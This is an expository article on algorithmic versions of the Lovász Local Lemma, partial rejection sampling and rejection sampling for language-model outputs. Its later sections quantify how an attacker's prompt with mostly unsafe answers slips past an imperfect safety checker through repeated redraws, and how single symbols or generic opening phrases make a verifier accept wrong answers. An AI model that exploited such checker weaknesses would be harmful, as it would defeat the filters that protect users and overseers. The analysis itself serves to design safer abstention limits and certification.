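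Suppose we record which clause the procedure redraws each time, along with the final values of all n variables. The next clause usually overlaps a recent one, so k − 1 bits are enough to record each redraw. A clause fails for only one setting of its variables, so we know their values just before each redraw. We can therefore work backwards from the final values and recover every random bit the procedure used.

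After T redraws, the procedure has used kT random bits, while the record has only n + (k − 1)T bits. Once T is larger than n, the record is T − n bits shorter than the random bits it encodes. The chance of compressing random bits by at least c bits is at most 2^(1 − c). With 1,000 variables and ten variables per clause, the record after 1,020 redraws would save 20 bits, so the chance that the procedure is still running then is at most about one in 500,000.

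### How many redraws 10,000 events need

For the list of 10,000 events with p = 0.01 and d = 20, we can set every x to 1/21. Each event then needs at most 1/20 of a redraw on average, so the whole list needs at most 500. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) gives the general bound of at most m/d redraws on average for m events of degree d.

The bound holds for any x that satisfies the lemma's condition, so we can choose x to lower it. With x = 0.013, the bound falls to about 132 redraws. The first draw contains 100 failures on average, so this is not much more than one redraw per initial failure.

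If we started again after every failure, the number of complete draws we would need depends much more on how the events are related. Suppose again that the events form groups of 21. In the table, events in the same group depend on the same variables, except in the row for independent events, where each event has its own variables.

| How the events behave | Average redraws | Average complete draws when starting again |
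|---|---|---|
| All events in a group happen together | 5 | 120 |
| All 10,000 events are independent | 101 | 4 × 10^43 |
| At most one event in a group happens | 127 | 6 × 10^48 |

Starting over is feasible only in the top row. Even there, each attempt redraws the whole output, while a partial redraw replaces only the variables of one event.

Each redraw can affect only the redrawn event and its neighbours, so at most 21 of the 10,000 events need another check.

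### What the procedure needs

To run the procedure, we need a checker that recognises every failure event, a list of the variables each event depends on, and a way to redraw those variables. If the checker misses some failures, the output may contain them. We don't need the events' probabilities to run the procedure, but we need bounds on them to know in advance that it will finish quickly. Moser and Tardos point out that earlier methods were more demanding because they had to compute conditional probabilities.

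The new values must be independent of everything drawn so far and follow the original distribution. Suppose a program asks a language model to write each section of a report in a separate call, from a fixed outline, and no call includes the text of another section. If sections 4 and 5 contradict each other, the procedure redraws both. The program could instead keep section 4 and ask the model for a new section 5 that agrees with it. That might work well, but the bound on the number of redraws wouldn't apply, because the new section wouldn't come from the original distribution.

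Valiant discusses a similar shortcut for logical formulas, which is to choose new values that satisfy the failed clause and as many others as possible. This uses less randomness per step, so the compression argument gives a weaker bound or none at all. He reports that in practice this greedy repair does much worse than random redrawing on some kinds of formula. It improves quickly at first and then stagnates or cycles.

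If a single model writes the whole report from beginning to end, we can still describe the text with independent variables, because the software uses a fresh random number to choose each token. But the model reads the opening before it writes any later section, so a failure in any of those sections depends on the random numbers used for the opening. All the failure events then share variables, and redrawing the variables of any one of them means starting the report again.

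*An Algorithmic Proof of the Lovász Local Lemma via Resampling Oracles* (Harvey and Vondrák, 2015) shows that this problem can remain even when the failure events are independent. In its example, n fair random bits form a number k, and the result is g^k in a finite field, where g is a fixed element whose powers run through all the nonzero elements. The result also has n bits, and the i-th failure event occurs when bit i of the result differs from bit i of a fixed target h.

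Each possible result comes from exactly one choice of the n bits, so the bits of the result are independent and each event has probability 1/2. The dependency graph needs no links, and checking an event is easy. But avoiding every event means finding a k with g^k = h, which is the discrete logarithm problem, and computer scientists believe that problem is hard. Every bit of the result depends on all the bits we drew, so redrawing the bits behind one event redraws everything.

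Even when the requirements are met, redrawing may produce clean outputs in different proportions than among the original system's clean outputs. Haeupler, Saha and Srinivasan show in *New Constructive Aspects of the Lovász Local Lemma* that the procedure still closely approximates the original system's distribution over clean outputs.

### Resampling oracles

Some random objects have no independent parts to redraw. In the example of ten people who review each other's reports, we can't give Ann a new report without taking it from somebody else. Harvey and Vondrák handle such cases with a resampling oracle, which is a repair step for a failure event A that meets two conditions:

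- If we take a random output in which A happens and apply the step, the result follows the original distribution.
- The step never causes an event that is not a neighbour of A.

If Ann has her own report, a suitable step is to pick one of the ten people at random, including Ann, and swap that person's report with Ann's. The result is a uniformly random assignment, so the first condition holds. The person who swaps with Ann receives hers, and everyone else keeps what they had, so the swap can't give anyone else their own report. The second condition therefore holds even if the graph has no links.

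On average, one person has their own report after the first assignment, and each swap fixes the problem with probability 9/10, so we need at most about 1.1 swaps on average. If we reassigned all the reports each time, we would need about 2.7 complete assignments on average.

Harvey and Vondrák also found efficient repair steps for random pairings of people and for random spanning trees, which are networks that connect every point without a loop. Their procedure repairs a set of unlinked failures in each round. The witness tree argument does not work in this general setting, so their bound on the number of repairs is weaker, at worst roughly the square of the Moser–Tardos bound. For the 10,000 events, the bound would be about 250,000 repairs instead of 500, up to a constant factor.

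When does such a step exist? Harvey and Vondrák give an exact answer. Let F be any event that can only become true, never false, when more of A's non-neighbours happen. A repair step for A exists if and only if

P(A and F) ≥ P(A) × P(F)

for every such F. This always holds when the ordinary lemma's independence condition does, so a repair step exists even in the discrete logarithm example, though it would be too slow to use if discrete logarithms are hard to compute. It also holds, without any links, for failures that all become more likely as the same independent quantities rise. Harvey and Vondrák don't know whether an efficient step always exists in that case.

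A language model that rewrites a faulty answer acts as a resampling oracle only if its rewritten answers follow the original distribution and the rewriting doesn't introduce unrelated failures. Either condition could easily fail to hold. Later work by Dimitris Achlioptas and Fotis Iliopoulos requires only that the repaired output approximately follow the original distribution.

### Repairing many parts at once

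Failures with no variables in common can be repaired at the same time. In each round, the parallel version of the algorithm picks as many failing events as it can without picking two that share a variable, then redraws the variables of all the events it picked. Moser and Tardos show that this takes few rounds if the event probabilities are below the lemma's limit by some fixed fraction. For the 10,000 events, the chance of needing 20 or more rounds is below 0.5%.

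The same idea works without a central controller. Suppose each event has its own processor, which exchanges messages only with the processors of neighbouring events. Computer scientists measure the running time in rounds of messages. For the Moser–Tardos algorithm, the number of rounds grows like (log n)² for n events. Later work by Kai-Min Chung, Seth Pettie and Hsin-Hao Su reduced this to log n under a stricter condition on p and d.

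These procedures can make other distributed programs more reliable. Suppose a program runs on a large network and each node has a small chance of producing a wrong result. We can treat the program's random bits as the variables and a wrong result at each node as a failure event. If the nodes can check their own results, the procedures find random bits for which every node succeeds.

Davies-Peck (2025), in *On the Locality of the Lovász Local Lemma*, studies how much of the network we must look at to settle one part of the output. For most events, we need only look at neighbours up to a distance that grows like log log n, where n is the number of events. Ignoring constant factors, that distance is about 3 for a billion events. We can also tell from the same neighbourhood which events may still need redrawing. Most processors can therefore finish early, although the slowest may need about log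 n rounds. A program can also work out one part of a very large output on request, without computing the rest.

In *LOCAL LLL in poly(log log n) Rounds*, Flin, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) reduce the time for the slowest processors as well, to a fixed power of log log n. They call an event dangerous if erasing some of the values near it could make it too likely. Before trying to avoid every failure, they look for an output in which dangerous events are not crowded together. Crowding requires many separate events to become dangerous at once, so it is much rarer than a single failure.

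Avoiding crowds is itself a local lemma problem, with rarer events and a larger degree, so the same step can be repeated. If the original events have probability d^(−1000), the exponent relative to each new degree grows from 1,000 to about 1,400, then 2,900, then 12,000. After a few steps, the events are so rare that a single random draw almost certainly avoids them all. The procedure then works back to the original problem. At each level, it erases the values around the dangerous events and fills them in again, which is easier because those events are spread out.

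According to the preprint, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 proved the result "with essentially no human advice". The human authors rewrote the paper and take responsibility for its correctness.

Neither result covers the list of 10,000 events. Davies-Peck requires p to be somewhat below d^(−10), which is about 10^(−13) when d is 20. Flin and colleagues require p × d^1000 to be below 1, so even with d = 2, each event would need a probability below about 10^(−301). They chose the exponent to keep the proof simple and say they can reduce it substantially. For now, the basic parallel version is the one with a guarantee for failure rates like 1%.

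### Beyond Shearer's limit

Kashyap Kolipaka and Mario Szegedy proved that the Moser–Tardos algorithm is efficient up to Shearer's limit. Independent variables can guarantee that a clean output exists somewhat beyond the limit if the dependency graph contains a ring of four or more events with no links across it, but that doesn't mean a fast search will find one.

He, Li and Sun (2021) show in *Moser-Tardos Algorithm* that the algorithm's guarantee extends beyond the limit for exactly these graphs. Because the variables are independent, some neighbouring events in such a ring must overlap, which makes an output with no failures easier to find.

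Their proof quantifies this effect. Suppose we pair up some of the neighbouring events, with no event in more than one pair, and the two events in each pair happen together with probability at least δ. We can then subtract δ²/17 from the probability of each paired event before checking Shearer's condition. If δ is 0.05, this lowers each of those probabilities by about 0.00015.

For events in a square grid, each linked to the four around it, Shearer's limit is about 0.1193, and He and colleagues' proven extension of the guarantee is only about 2 × 10^(−22). The true gain may be larger. According to one conjecture, the algorithm is efficient whenever the graph and the probabilities guarantee a clean output for events determined by independent variables.

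## What distribution the repaired output follows

The Moser–Tardos algorithm returns an output with no failures, but there are usually many such outputs, and it may be more likely to return some than others. The natural standard for comparison is the conditional distribution, which is the system's original output distribution restricted to failure-free outputs and rescaled so that the probabilities add to 1. If one failure-free output was originally twice as likely as another, it is still twice as likely in the conditional distribution. Redrawing the whole output until it has no failures gives exactly this distribution, but redrawing only the faulty parts, as Moser–Tardos does, often gives a different one.

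### A report with three sections

Suppose a program draws the three sections of a report independently, and each section includes a certain anecdote with probability 1/2. A failure occurs when two neighbouring sections both include it. Five of the eight equally likely drafts have no failure, so each of those five has probability 20% conditional on no failure.

Now suppose the program uses the Moser–Tardos algorithm, and redraws sections 1 and 2 first if both pairs fail. We can work out how often it returns each report:

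| Sections that tell the anecdote | Conditional distribution | Moser–Tardos |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 22.2% |
| Only section 1 | 20% | 16.7% |
| Only section 2 | 20% | 22.2% |
| Only section 3 | 20% | 22.2% |
| Sections 1 and 3 | 20% | 16.7% |

Reports that open with the anecdote appear too rarely. The program redraws sections 2 and 3 only if section 1 doesn't contain the anecdote, because otherwise it would redraw sections 1 and 2. This repair leaves section 1 unchanged, so it never produces a report that opens with the anecdote. Choosing at random between two failing pairs changes some of the figures but doesn't remove the bias. The report with the anecdote in sections 1 and 3 still appears 16.7% of the time.

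Haeupler, Saha and Srinivasan's result limits how much more often a given kind of output can appear after the repairs than before. But Guo, Jerrum and Liu point out in *Uniform Sampling through the Lovász Local Lemma* (2016) that earlier results about the algorithm's output do not guarantee that it follows the conditional distribution, or even a close approximation to it.

This matters for a learned model because a list of failure events only separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. Everything else the model has learned, such as which wording is natural or which delivery route drivers prefer, is in the probabilities it gives to the acceptable outputs. A repair procedure that always returned the same valid route would have no failures, but it would lose that information. Bias also distorts estimates. If we used the repaired reports to estimate how often a clean report opens with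 the anecdote, we would get 33% instead of 40%.

### When redrawing is exact

Guo and colleagues found a condition under which the output of the Moser–Tardos algorithm follows the conditional distribution exactly. This condition, called the extremal condition, requires that two failure events that share a variable can never both happen. They call the algorithm partial rejection sampling when they use it this way, a name they took from earlier work by Henry Cohn, Robin Pemantle and James Propp.

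The formula with seven variables in the previous section meets the condition. Its clauses are "a or b or c", "(not c) or d or e" and "(not e) or f or g". The first two can't both fail, because the first fails only if c is false and the second only if c is true. The last two can't both fail either, because the second fails only if e is false and the third only if e is true. The algorithm therefore returns each of the formula's 82 satisfying assignments with equal probability. The report with the anecdote doesn't meet the condition, because both pairs of sections fail if all three sections include the anecdote.

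Jerrum (2021), in *Fundamentals of Partial Rejection Sampling*, gives a short proof of the output's distribution, using the same lists of random values as the proof that the algorithm stops. Once the algorithm has finished, the current entries in these lists form a clean output, and the discarded entries before them caused all the redraws.

If we replace the current entries with a different clean output and run the algorithm again, the same redraws are still possible, since the discarded entries haven't changed, and they lead to a clean output at the same point. Under the extremal condition, two events that fail at the same time share no variables, so redrawing one leaves the other unchanged, and every order of redraws ends at the same entries.

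The record of redraws is therefore the same whichever clean output we put at the end. Given that record, each clean output has probability proportional to its original probability, as the conditional distribution requires.

This argument fails for the report with the anecdote. Suppose the program redraws sections 2 and 3 and finishes with no anecdote in section 1. If section 1 had told the anecdote, the program would have redrawn sections 1 and 2 instead, so the record would be different.

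Under the extremal condition, we can choose which failing event to redraw by any rule, even one that depends on the system clock, or redraw all of them at once. We can also give up after a fixed number of redraws without biasing the outputs the algorithm does return, because the proof applies to each record separately.

Guo and colleagues also give the exact cost:

expected redraws = P(exactly one event happens) / P(no event happens)

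For the formula with seven variables, this is 22/41, or about 0.54. The general bound in the previous section was 0.75.

The saving can be much larger. Suppose we give each link in a network a random direction, and a node fails if all its links point towards it. Two linked nodes can't both fail, because the link between them points towards only one of them. In a ring of 20 nodes, only two of the 2^20 possible choices have no failures, the ones in which all links point the same way round. On average, redrawing every link whenever any node fails would take 524,288 draws, while partial rejection sampling takes 190 redraws of two links each.

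An exact method can still be slow. Guo and colleagues construct a formula with 100 clauses that meets the extremal condition and has a satisfying assignment, but needs at least 3^25 (about 850 billion) redraws on average. If the events' probabilities are below Shearer's limit by some fixed margin, the number of redraws is guaranteed to grow at most in proportion to the number of events.

Events that meet the extremal condition are also the worst case in Shearer's theorem. Failures with a shared cause are usually easier to avoid, but they often happen together, which the extremal condition doesn't allow, so the theorem about exact output doesn't cover them.

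Sometimes we can meet the extremal condition by defining the failures differently. Suppose each one-way link in a network works or breaks at random, and every node needs a working route to a central server. A group of nodes is cut off if no working link leads out of it. If we count every cut-off group as a failure, two failures can overlap. But the nodes shared by two cut-off groups are also cut off, so if we count only cut-off groups that contain no smaller cut-off group, the failures never overlap. The clean outputs stay the same, and the new events meet the condition. Jerrum and Heng Guo used this idea to develop the first efficient method with a proven guarantee for estimating the chance that a network stays connected when its links fail at random.

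### Redrawing more than the failures

Guo and colleagues also give a version of partial rejection sampling for events that can happen together. It starts with the failing events and checks their neighbours. If the values a neighbour shares with the failing events would still allow it to happen, the procedure adds that neighbour to the set of events to redraw. It repeats this until the shared values rule out every neighbour of the set, and then redraws all the variables in the set.

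If neighbouring sections of a report must not both tell the anecdote, the procedure redraws each run of two or more consecutive sections that tell it, along with the section on either side. In a three-section report, every failure means redrawing the whole report. In a longer report, the procedure usually leaves most of the text unchanged. If a report has 1,000 sections and each tells the anecdote with probability 0.1, discarding whole reports until one has no faults would take about 10,000 complete drafts, while the procedure needs roughly ten redraws, most of them covering four sections.

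Redrawing the sections on either side of the run removes the bias. If sections 4 and 5 both tell the anecdote and the run ends there, we know that section 6 doesn't. Keeping section 6 would therefore make the anecdote too rare in that part of the final report.

Whenever this procedure stops, its output follows the conditional distribution exactly, but it can be slow because, in the worst case, every repair redraws everything. Guo and colleagues prove that the procedure is fast if pd² is below a constant and a further condition limits how far the set tends to spread. For logical formulas, this condition requires clauses that share any variables to share many of them.

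### The price of the conditional distribution

Any efficient sampling procedure probably needs a bound on pd². Earlier work by Ivona Bezáková and colleagues implies that even approximate sampling is NP-hard once pd² is above some constant, and computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for NP-hard problems. The local lemma requires only that pd be small, so sampling clean outputs fairly can be hard even when finding one is easy.

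For logical formulas in which every clause has 30 variables, the local lemma guarantees a satisfying assignment when each variable appears in up to about 13 million clauses. But sampling the satisfying assignments evenly is already NP-hard at about 164,000 clauses per variable.

*Sampling Constraint Satisfaction Solutions in the Local Lemma Regime* (Feng, He and Yin, 2020) describes one reason sampling is harder. A common way to sample is to start from one clean output and take a random walk that changes one variable at a time, but these steps may not connect all the clean outputs. In the ring of 20 nodes, for example, a walk that starts with all links pointing clockwise can't reverse any link without causing a failure, so it never reaches the other clean output.

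Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping the values of each variable and walking between the groups. Their general theorem applies only when failures are extremely rare. Even with d = 2, each event must have a probability below about 10^(−466). Their bounds for logical formulas and colouring problems are much better. Later methods required p to shrink like d^(−7) and then d^(−5), with further limits depending on the number of variables in each event and the number of values each variable can take.

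In August 2026, Liu, Wang, Yin, Zhang and Zhou reached d^(−2) for a related problem, approximate counting. Their result, as Achlioptas (2026) reports in *A sampling Lovász Local Lemma*, covers all events determined by independent variables with equally likely values, provided that

4 e p (d + 1)² ≤ 1

Under this condition, an efficient algorithm can estimate the number of clean outputs to within any chosen percentage. We can then divide by the total number of outputs to estimate the chance that a random run is clean. The local lemma's lower bound on this chance can be far below the true value, as the table of 10,000 events showed.

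Liu and colleagues left open whether sampling is possible under the same condition. Achlioptas proved in September 2026 that it is. His algorithm always returns a clean output. The probability that this output falls in any given set differs from the set's probability under the conditional distribution by at most ε, which we can choose to be as small as we like.

The sampling condition is much stricter than the one for existence:

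| | Existence: ep(d + 1) ≤ 1 | Sampling: 4ep(d + 1)² ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest d when p = 0.01 | 35 | 2 |
| Largest p when d = 2 | 0.12 | 0.010 |
| Largest p when d = 20 | 0.0175 | 0.0002 |

The report of a thousand paragraphs, with p = 0.01 and d = 2, narrowly meets the sampling condition, as long as its errors depend only on independent choices among equally likely values. The list of 10,000 events with p = 0.01 and d = 20 exceeds the limit by a factor of about 48.

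Achlioptas also proves a version that uses the actual number of events within two links of any event, including the event itself. If that number is Q, the condition 4ep(Q + 1) ≤ 1 is enough. When the 10,000 events form separate groups of 21, Q is 21 and the largest permitted p rises from 0.0002 to about 0.004. As with cluster expansion, the condition permits a larger p when an event's neighbours are mostly linked to each other.

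### How Achlioptas's algorithm works

A standard way to turn counting into sampling is to set the variables one at a time. For each possible value of the next variable, we count the clean outputs that remain, then choose a value with probability proportional to its count. But fixing variables can break the condition that makes counting efficient. For example, a clause with 20 variables initially fails with probability about one in a million. If none of the first 19 values satisfies the clause, that probability rises to 1/2.

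Achlioptas counts clean outputs only for shorter lists of events, made by deleting events from the original list, and never fixes variables before counting. Deleting events can't raise p or d, so the condition still holds.

The algorithm starts with a random output and an empty list of failure events. It then adds the events one at a time, adjusting the output after each addition to be a random draw from all outputs that avoid the events added so far.

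In the report with three sections, the eight drafts start with probability 1/8 each. Adding the failure for sections 1 and 2 removes two drafts, and the other six should then have probability 1/6 each. Adding the failure for sections 2 and 3 removes one more, the draft with the anecdote in just those two sections. Its probability of 1/6 should be shared equally among the five remaining drafts. Redrawing sections 2 and 3 would share it among only three of them, which gives the biased figures in the table for Moser–Tardos. A fair adjustment therefore sometimes has to change section 1 too, even though it had no part in the failure.

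The algorithm makes each adjustment by a random walk. At each step, it picks a region around the new event and changes the values inside it. The probability of picking a region depends on how many ways there are to fill in the rest of the output after deleting every event that touches the region. The walk can pass through outputs with failures. It can also reach several clean outputs before it stops, because always stopping at the first one can introduce bias.

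There may be exponentially many regions to choose from. But under the sampling condition, the chance that the walk ever uses a region falls exponentially with the region's size, fast enough to outweigh the growing number of regions. The algorithm can therefore ignore all but fairly small regions, limit the number of steps and use approximate counts while keeping the total error below ε.

Suppose there are n variables with D possible values each, and m events that involve at most k variables each. The running time is at most

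(n + m/ε)^(O(k d log D))

where O(...) hides a constant factor. If k, d and D are fixed, this is polynomial in n and m, but the exponent can be large. For example, take 1,000 true-or-false variables, 1,000 events, d = 2 and ε = 0.01. An event needs at least seven such variables for its probability to be low enough, so the exponent is some constant times 14. If that constant were 1, the bound would be about 10^70 steps. The algorithm may be much faster than its bound, but for now the result is a theoretical one.

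Jain, Mizgerd and Pham (2026), in *A General Counting and Sampling Lovász Local Lemma*, proved a more general result independently in the same month. Their variables can have any distribution, as long as they are independent. This matters for learned models, which rarely give all options the same probability. Each event can also have its own probability. As in the general form of the local lemma, the condition asks for a number xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each event Aᵢ, such that

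P(Aᵢ) ≤ c × xᵢ × ∏ (1 − xⱼ)

Here the product runs over all events within two links of Aᵢ, not just its neighbours, and c is a small constant. The average running time is polynomial, and its exponent doesn't depend on k, d or D.

Jain and colleagues show that c = 1/100 works and say they did not try to find the best value. With this constant, the thousand-paragraph report would need an error probability below about 0.0008 per paragraph, compared with 0.010 under the condition that Liu and colleagues and Achlioptas use. The theorem by Jain and colleagues has a much better running time, but it currently requires rarer failures.

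### NELSON

Jiang, Gu and Xue built partial rejection sampling into a learned generator well before these results, in *Learning Markov Random Fields for Combinatorial Structures* (2022). Their system, NELSON (short for Neural Lovász Sampler), trains a Markov random field, a model that gives each possible output a score and makes higher-scoring outputs exponentially more likely.

Training raises the scores of real examples and lowers those of samples from the current model. If most samples break the rules, the model mostly learns to tell valid outputs from invalid ones. NELSON therefore repairs each sample by redrawing the variables in every broken rule until no rule is broken. Jiang and colleagues wrote each step as simple arithmetic on arrays, so a graphics processor can repair many samples at once.

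NELSON was tested on three tasks. In one, the model learned which solutions of a random logical formula appeared most often in its training data. The table shows the results for the largest formulas. CMSGen samples solutions without using the model's probabilities, while the Gibbs sampler uses them to change one variable at a time. A log-likelihood closer to zero means the trained model gives the real examples a higher probability.

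| Sampler | Minutes per training iteration | Valid samples | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| NELSON | 34 | 100% | −294 |
| CMSGen | 177 | 100% | −533 |
| Gibbs sampler | 855 | 34% | −296 |

Training with any of six other samplers (XOR, WAPS, WeightGen, KUS, QuickSampler and UniGen) timed out at this size.

NELSON's samples were 100% valid because the procedure stops only when every rule holds, which would be true however badly the model had learned. The log-likelihoods are more informative. CMSGen's samples were also all valid, but they didn't reflect the model's probabilities, and CMSGen produced by far the worst model. Two thirds of the Gibbs sampler's samples broke the rules, yet it produced a model almost as good as NELSON's. On smaller formulas, of size 100, the Gibbs sampler's model was better, with a log-likelihood of −36 against −49 for NELSON's. In this experiment, reflecting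 the model's probabilities mattered more for learning than validity did.

Another task was to choose directions for the links in a network so that every node has at least one link pointing away from it. On 40-node networks, one pass through the training data took 0.9 minutes with NELSON, 6 minutes with CMSGen and 777 minutes with the Gibbs sampler. NELSON and CMSGen again produced only valid samples, while 47% to 85% of the Gibbs sampler's samples were valid on networks of 7 to 11 nodes.

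In the last task, NELSON generated delivery routes that visit each of 29 Bavarian cities exactly once. It produced a batch of 100 valid routes in 0.3 seconds on average, after about 50 rounds of redraws. Jiang and colleagues do not compare NELSON with other samplers on this task.

The network task meets the extremal condition, so NELSON's samples there follow the model's conditional distribution exactly. The delivery task doesn't meet it, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if the first three stops are all the same city, stops 1 and 2 clash and so do stops 2 and 3. A large random formula almost certainly doesn't meet it either. If two of its clauses share exactly one variable, they have a 50% chance of needing the same value for it, in which case both can fail at once. NELSON's samples were still good enough to train an accurate model of the formula's solutions, but the theorem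 doesn't explain why.

NELSON also requires the variables to be independent before the rules apply. Jiang and colleagues point out that a model that assigns weights to combinations of variables can be rewritten in this form by adding a new variable for each combination, along with rules that force the new variable to match it. But these rules can break the extremal condition. Suppose a new variable z must be true exactly when x and y are both true. The usual rules include "if z, then x" and "if z, then y", and both fail when z is true and x and y are false.

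### When the parts depend on each other

Language models don't choose the parts of a text independently, and this can bias a repair even if there is only one possible failure. Suppose half of a model's drafts have a technical opening and half a simple one, and the next paragraph contains an error half the time after a technical opening but never after a simple one. A quarter of all drafts are then technical and error-free, and half are simple and error-free, so the conditional distribution contains one technical text for every two simple ones.

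Now suppose that we keep the opening and have the model rewrite the second paragraph until it has no error. This keeps every opening, so half, rather than a third, of the finished texts are technical. The same thing can happen with a masked diffusion model, which generates text by filling in hidden words based on the visible ones. It can hide a faulty passage and fill it in again while keeping the text on both sides, but that text may have made the passage likely to fail.

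A user might prefer the repaired texts because they keep the original mix of topics, while the conditional distribution shifts away from topics on which the model makes more errors. Sampling from the conditional distribution requires discarding some technical openings along with the faulty paragraphs that follow them.

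## Rejecting whole outputs and declining to answer

Discarding a whole text because one paragraph is faulty seems wasteful, but a language model's text has no independent parts that we could safely keep. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, write the probability of a text as a product with one factor for each token:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

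Each factor depends on all earlier tokens, so redrawing one sentence changes the probabilities of everything after it. Even if we also redraw the rest of the text, the result can be biased in the same way as the texts with technical openings.

Rejection sampling avoids the problem by drawing complete texts until one passes the checker. If the model's texts pass with probability a, the chance that the first accepted text is y is

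P(y) + (1 − a)P(y) + (1 − a)²P(y) + … = P(y)/a

This is exactly the probability of y in the conditional distribution. The argument holds however the failure events depend on each other, as long as the draws for the same prompt are independent and the checker never makes mistakes.

### What rejection costs

The average number of draws is 1/a. In Eliav's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 followed all 40 rules in 23.8% of its essays, so an essay that follows them all would take about 4.2 draws on average if every prompt were equally hard. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, for test files for the database program SQLite, and only 2 of 500 files had valid syntax. At that rate, a valid file takes 250 draws on average, but with only two successes, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 2,000.

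When prompts differ in difficulty, getting an accepted output takes more draws on average than the overall acceptance rate suggests. If half the prompts have an acceptance rate of 90% and the other half 1%, the overall rate is 45.5%. Prompts that all had that rate would need an average of 2.2 draws each, but the actual average is about 51 because the hard prompts need 100 draws each on average.

We can avoid some of these draws when a program can tell partway through a text that the text can no longer be valid. The usual shortcut is to block every token that would make the text invalid and rescale the probabilities of the rest. This guarantees valid syntax if the text ends, but it has the same bias as rewriting only the second paragraph, because it keeps openings as often as the model writes them, even if they rarely lead to a valid text.

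Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, found a way to save draws without this bias. Suppose a valid text is a sum of the digits 0 and 1, such as 1+0+1, and the model writes "0++". No continuation can repair this, so the procedure records "0++" as a dead end. It also records every other dead end it could have entered along the way, such as starting with "+" or writing "01". On later draws, it multiplies the probability of each next token a after the text u by

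p(ua) / p(u)

where p(u) is the chance that the model, continuing from u, avoids all the recorded dead ends. An opening that often leads to dead ends therefore becomes less likely, by exactly the amount that the conditional distribution requires.

In an example with made-up probabilities, recording only "0++" removes 0.09 of the probability of a later rejection, while recording all the dead ends removes more than 0.6. In some tests on program inputs, the version that records only the rejected text still rejected over 99% of draws after 1,000 samples. The version that records all the dead ends rejected between 70% and 95% after 100 samples.

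Some failures are much easier to detect early than others. A program can stop a text as soon as a forbidden password appears, but it can't detect that a required sentence is missing until the text ends.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues take a different approach and start from one valid text. They pick a random point, redraw everything after it with the invalid tokens blocked, and then accept or refuse the new text w' in place of the old text w. The acceptance probability is the smaller of 1 and

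P(w') × q(w | w') / (P(w) × q(w' | w))

where q(w' | w) is the chance of proposing w' from w. This test corrects the bias of blocking, but only gradually. The distribution approaches the conditional distribution as the number of steps grows, and after a few steps it may still be far off.

### A checker that makes mistakes

Suppose 5% of a model's answers to a prompt are unsafe. A checker misses 10% of the unsafe answers and wrongly rejects 2% of the safe ones. Then 0.5% of all answers are unsafe and accepted, and 93.1% are safe and accepted, so about 0.5% of the accepted answers are unsafe.

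Now suppose an attacker finds a prompt for which 99% of answers are unsafe. Then 9.9% of all answers to it are unsafe and accepted, and 0.98% are safe and accepted. So about 91% of accepted answers are unsafe, even though the checker is as accurate as before.

It's easier to see why in terms of odds, meaning the number of unsafe answers for each safe one:

odds after checking = odds before checking × miss rate / (1 − false alarm rate)

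The checker here multiplies the odds that an answer is unsafe by about 0.1, which is enough when those odds are 5 to 95 but not when they are 99 to 1. Drawing more answers to the same prompt can't improve the odds, because the number of draws doesn't appear in the formula. If safe answers are rare enough, nearly every answer that passes is an unsafe one the checker missed.

Real checkers can be worse than this one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of checkers for training, reports a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. If a checker had the same error rates on safety, about 2% of the answers it accepted would be unsafe for the ordinary prompt and about 98% for the attacker's. Another checker, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in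 that test were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

These error rates can also change. *Checking the Checkers* describes tests in which a single symbol or a generic opening phrase raised the average share of wrong answers that Llama-3-70B accepted to 80.6%. The share for OpenAI's o1 was 6.0%. If a model's answers to some prompt tend to contain such a phrase, redrawing will keep producing answers that contain it.

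### Limiting the number of draws

Limiting the number of draws, and declining to answer if none passes, reduces the harm. The table uses the first checker, which has a 10% miss rate and a 2% false alarm rate.

| Draws allowed | Ordinary prompt: no answer | Ordinary prompt: unsafe answer | Attacker's prompt: no answer | Attacker's prompt: unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 0.5% | 89% | 10% |
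| 3 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 71% | 27% |
| 10 | almost never | 0.5% | 32% | 62% |
| No limit | never | 0.5% | never | 91% |

The second and third draws almost eliminate abstention on the ordinary prompt. Further draws mostly help the attacker.

We don't know which kind of prompt we have, but repeated rejections are evidence that it's a bad one. Suppose one prompt in a hundred is like the attacker's. Of the answers that pass on the first draw, 0.6% are unsafe. This share rises to 17% on the third draw, 69% on the fourth and 89% on the fifth. If an unsafe answer does four times as much harm as a safe answer does good, an answer is worth returning only if its chance of being unsafe is below 20%. The best limit is then three draws, even if extra draws take no time or compute.

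Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in code. They drew 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and used its original tests to decide which to accept. They then used a larger set of tests to find which accepted solutions were wrong. The share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because models solved the easy problems quickly and the hard ones remained. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they tested. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was to make no attempts.

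Those models are old, and the best limit for a current model could be quite different. The share of wrong solutions also rose much faster for some models than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. But some finite limit will usually be best when the checker makes mistakes and prompts vary a lot in difficulty.

A user who needs an answer may count an abstention as a failure, in which case abstentions belong on the list of failure events too. Abstention also gives fewer answers to people whose legitimate questions happen to be hard.

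### Keeping a model on one subject

Rejection can also give a guarantee that holds for every prompt, including prompts that an attacker designs. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use it to keep a chatbot within a permitted domain, such as medicine. Their method, VALID, needs two models. A capable general model L writes the answers. A small guide model G, which has only seen texts from the domain, computes how likely each answer is without reading the prompt. VALID accepts an answer y with N tokens if

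L(y | prompt) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)

where k sets how strict the test is. After T rejections, VALID abstains.

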